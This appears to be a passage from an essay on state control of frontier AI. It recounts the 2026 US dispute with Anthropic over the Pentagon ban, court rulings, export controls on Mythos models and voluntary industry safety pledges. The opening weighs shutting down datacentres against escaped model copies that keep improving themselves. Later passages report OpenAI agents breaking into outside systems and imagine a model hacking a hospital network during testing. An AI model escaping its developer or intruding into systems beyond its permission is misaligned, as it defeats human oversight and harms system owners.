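The opposing case is that governments already have most of the control they need, because AI runs on physical machines. The largest datacentres use as much electricity as a city and can't be moved, and a government can cut off their power without understanding the models they run. Barnett accepts that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large sites, mainly in the United States, and that a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips. In his plan, the last resort is to switch off the chips and let rival states inspect them.

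This argument also works fairly well against stolen or hidden copies. A model running on a few chips can do only the work of a small team, while Amodei's "country of geniuses" needs millions of copies and therefore large datacentres. Barnett replies that a small team of copies doing AI research could keep finding better methods until they needed fewer chips. That seems possible, but they would have little computing power for experiments and would probably progress much more slowly than the company they had escaped from.

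The disruption from switching off would be a bigger obstacle. The same buildings may serve hospitals, banks and a billion users. Police or armies would also lose the leading company's AI, if they had come to depend on it as Cotra expects. A government could in principle order a company to stop training and leave its existing models running, roughly as OpenAI did to itself in September. But the same chips can both train and run models, so officials would need a reliable way to check that the company had stopped training.

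Governments would also have to decide when to order a shutdown. An American president could probably shut down any American datacentre today. To shut down the right one in time, the president would need to know that an unreleased model had started to improve itself, and the company developing it might be the only source of that information.

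## How the US government treated the strongest models in 2026

In 2026 the US government had to decide several times how to treat a company, usually Anthropic, whose models were among the world's strongest. Between February and June the Pentagon banned Anthropic as a security risk, other agencies began using its newest model, and the Commerce Department barred foreigners from the two models that followed. By the end of September the White House was relying on promises from the whole industry.

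### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic received Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026 the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but the terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

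Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those terms, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or switch off a model it had delivered. It had to trust the Pentagon to follow the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law hadn't anticipated. If he was right about surveillance, a promise to obey the law offered little protection, since some uses would be lawful only because no legislature had considered them. The Pentagon also had a reasonable case, because voters can remove a president who misuses the army but have no such power over Amodei.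 However, both uses would be very helpful to a leader planning a coup.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the Pentagon would be treating the company as a danger to national security in one case and as essential to it in the other. Rozenshtein had thought that a believable threat alone might change Anthropic's behaviour, but the company refused on 26 February.

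### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to stop. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against the company, with civil and criminal consequences, if it was unhelpful during that time.

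About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Under that rule, a firm that made boots for the army would have had to stop using Claude for its accounting. Taken literally, the rule also covered Amazon and Google, which sell computing power to both the military and Anthropic.

Agencies obeyed quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and within a week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems. The written justification came later, in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

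Michael argued in the memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

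The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because it had another supplier. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the military. But although the Pentagon feared that Claude might fail in battle, it gave itself up to 180 days to remove the model, which suggests that it already depended on Claude to some extent.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts:

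| | The older procurement law (Section 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

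In late March Lin temporarily blocked the wider ban. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. In a passage quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. After these two decisions, Anthropic couldn't win Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, according to the news site MeriTalk. Defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

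Lin gave her final ruling exactly six months after Trump's post. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude, and admitted that the model was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody can inspect. It still didn't trust the company. Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing them, which violated its right to free speech, and that they should have given it a hearing first. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had made much the same point in May, arguing that a government that didn't trust the company could stop doing business with it.

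The appeals court judges read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny explains that they held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions didn't matter. Anthropic had argued that it couldn't interfere with a model once the Pentagon had it. The judges answered that the Pentagon would need newer versions, and that Anthropic shaped each one's behaviour through training.

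The court's reasoning could matter more for superintelligence than the result does. The judges recognized that anyone who relies on a fast-improving AI also relies on whoever trains the next version, a concern similar to Cotra's about police forces and armies. But their answer to this dependence gives the government a good deal of power over every supplier. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. She thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate subversion, not for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

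On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The company had warned that the ban could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, but it completed its record stock market launch in November.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, about five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that much of the government wanted. It was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic decided not to sell it to the public and set up Project Glasswing to let chosen organizations use it for defence. The project's launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access.

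Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting any outsiders use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports from around that time that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos. NASA had stopped using at least some of Anthropic's services after Trump's order in February. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was still defending its claim that Anthropic was a threat to national security.

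Lin saw this as evidence that officials had never really feared sabotage. They may instead have decided that the model was useful enough to justify the risk, or officials may have disagreed with each other. In any case, the ban didn't keep the government away from a model it thought it needed.

Banks were a worry because a criminal with a similar model could look for weaknesses in the systems that move money. Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large American banks about the danger. Central bankers and finance ministers also discussed it at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Washington that month. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said such AI could make it easier for criminals to find flaws in core computer systems.

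Britain's AI Security Institute could test Mythos, but most governments could only ask Anthropic for access. A central bank outside the programme had to rely on Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do, and on software companies to fix the flaws the model found. Anthropic, an American company, was deciding who could use the model first to find flaws in their systems. No law required it to consult the countries it left out, or would have required it to warn them if it had kept the model secret.

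### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched two stronger models on 9 June. It kept Mythos 5 for selected users and released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that both models were subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to send them abroad or to let any foreign national use them inside the United States. The order covered even Anthropic's employees who weren't US citizens, according to Fortune (2026).

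By late that night, Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone, although Lutnick hadn't told it to cut off Americans. A company that sells a chatbot to the public doesn't normally know its customers' citizenship, and Anthropic faced penalties if a foreigner got access. Its older models kept working, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out, so most customers could switch to a slightly weaker one.

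Officials gave several reasons. One told Axios that another company's claim to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards had alarmed the administration. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Two days later, a senior official put more blame on Anthropic, saying that its recklessness in dealing with the weaknesses had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

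Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said that the problem was narrow, that the company had received no detailed written evidence, and that Lutnick hadn't specified the security concerns. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

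These accounts don't directly contradict each other, because a narrow weakness can still frighten officials whose own networks are badly protected. But outsiders couldn't judge how serious the weakness was, because the government didn't publish its evidence.

The official who spoke to Axios didn't name the company that had raised the alarm. Other press reports linked the warning to Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Claude through its cloud service, but also builds its own AI models. If those reports are right, the government acted on a warning from a private company with several interests in the outcome, though Amazon's ties to Anthropic make a simple plot to hurt a competitor seem unlikely.

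Critics complained that the government had left out its own experts. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested Anthropic's models and was the obvious body to check the other company's claim, but the official who spoke to Axios did not mention any such check.

*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. They had lasted 18 days. The government may have retreated because it didn't want to damage a leading American company, and Cowen had listed reasons of that kind soon after the order. But Commerce may also have ended the controls because they were no longer needed, since the official had predicted from the start that the lockdown might need only a few weeks. The reversal is only moderate evidence that Washington can't keep up this kind of pressure.

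### Rules that companies could refuse

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order that let the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the companies agreed. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, had kept a licensing system out of the order because he thought one would favour the biggest companies. But the Commerce Department then required one of those companies to get a licence.

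The White House settled the details of its framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on 4 August. It didn't plan to publish them, and only a select group of companies would know how the government vetted models, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Smaller developers were unhappy about this, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. They had reason to be, since a company can't easily prepare for tests it isn't allowed to read about.

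The commitment of 29 September followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into several outside systems. Trump signed it with Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Elon Musk, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company agreed to keep strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board read the auditor's reports. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should also monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking into other systems.

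If an auditor found that a company's newest model had broken into a hospital's network during testing, the auditor would tell the board committee, which could order the company to fix the problem. But the commitment has no enforcement mechanism, so if the directors preferred to launch on time, the government might never find out.

Trump said he would name a person to oversee the companies' agreement to police their own AI development, and a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but he gave no details of their powers (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the agreed steps into law over time, and Zuckerberg called the steps a start. Some of the companies were already doing part of what they had promised.

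The same day, Trump said he would "never stifle" AI. He also instructed federal agencies to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). After months of using the term for today's chatbots, officials might be slower to notice if a real superintelligence arrived.

Congress did little to fill the gap. The bill to narrow the Defense Production Act had cleared a House committee, and Senator Blackburn's draft mentioned nationalization, but Duball describes Congress as deadlocked on AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the ideas in an earlier House report on AI were obsolete because of technical progress. Trump still opposed federal legislation.

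### Talk of government shares

Government ownership also came up repeatedly. On 5 June, a week before the export controls, Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026).

In July, Altman was reportedly suggesting that all the leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to American public funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by then (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*). Asked again about a stake around the end of September, Trump replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He also threatened penalties for AI agents that went out of control (Stan, 2026,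 *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

After four months of discussion, the administration had not bought a stake. It was willing to own shares, since it had taken stakes in about a dozen other companies. But a 5% stake would not have given Hegseth the contract terms he wanted or let Lutnick keep two models away from foreigners, and both men had faster ways to do these things.

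### The forecasts against the record

People who expect the state to take control were right about how quickly it could act. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to change its terms, and Lutnick stopped two models three days after their launch. Neither action required state ownership of the company. But in soft nationalization, control is supposed to build up gradually, and the clearest case of direct control over a model lasted 18 days before the White House went back to voluntary arrangements. The Pentagon's ban lasted much longer, but it pushed the company away from the government. Anyone who still expects a takeover could reply that officials have now learned how quickly they can stop a model and will remember this in a worse emergency.

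The view that AI would stay in private hands was mostly right about ownership but mostly wrong about public rules. Bostrom wanted a host government that bound itself in advance, and Amodei wanted mandatory tests set out in law. Instead, companies made voluntary promises, and officials occasionally issued orders that few people expected. Companies weren't entirely free to refuse, though. By August every company involved knew what had happened to Anthropic in June, and a developer that declined a voluntary review might have wondered what the Commerce Department would do next.

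No company appeared strong enough to defy the state. Anthropic turned off its best products on a Friday night because of a letter, and it defended itself against the government mainly by hiring lawyers. They won a good deal from Judge Lin but couldn't get the Pentagon's exclusion lifted. After her ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

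Events in 2026 were less reassuring about heads of government. Agencies carried out an order from Trump on the day he posted it, before anyone had written down a legal basis. In January, Hegseth also told his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, which would have made it hard for a supplier to limit surveillance or autonomous weapons and keep the Pentagon as a customer. Forethought had hoped that such limits would make a coup harder. Courts did step in, and Lin's first ruling came within a month, which is fast for a court, but a month would be a long time during an intelligence explosion.

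The evidence on public dependence is weaker. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and customers could go back to older models, so nobody had time to become dependent on it. The Pentagon's 180-day phase-out is better evidence of how reliance builds up, but the Pentagon could still plan its exit.

Foreign governments had even less say than American customers. Their citizens lost access to both models overnight because of a decision in Washington, and regained it the same way. None of these episodes led to the sabotage or threats of war that some strategists predict. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he saw little reason to cooperate further, asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" Rugaber and colleagues quote him as saying that the United States was leading.

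### Why these cases are a limited test

None of these models was close to a superintelligence. Mythos Preview was exceptional at finding flaws in software, but it couldn't plan a military campaign or run an economy. Officials treated it as a fairly familiar security problem. They could regulate who used it much as they regulate who buys encryption equipment or missile parts. They had little reason to think that an 18-day delay or a lost contract might decide who governed the country.

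The government also knew about each model before acting. Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos Preview and launched Fable 5 publicly. A company that kept its strongest system for its own research would give the Commerce Department no launch to react to. If officials found out, export controls might still hurt the company by forcing its foreign staff to stop work, but its American employees could keep using the system.

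All of this happened under one administration that had quarrelled openly with Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to punish the company for its "arrogance". A different president might not have issued the ban, or a less outspoken company might have avoided it, so the episode may reflect the people involved more than how governments generally behave.

The biggest difference is that Anthropic had close rivals. In February, Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and he had a deal with one of them within days. If Anthropic had controlled the only superintelligence, banning it from defence work would have left the military without the most powerful technology in the world. The Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's two conditions or find a way to take the system.
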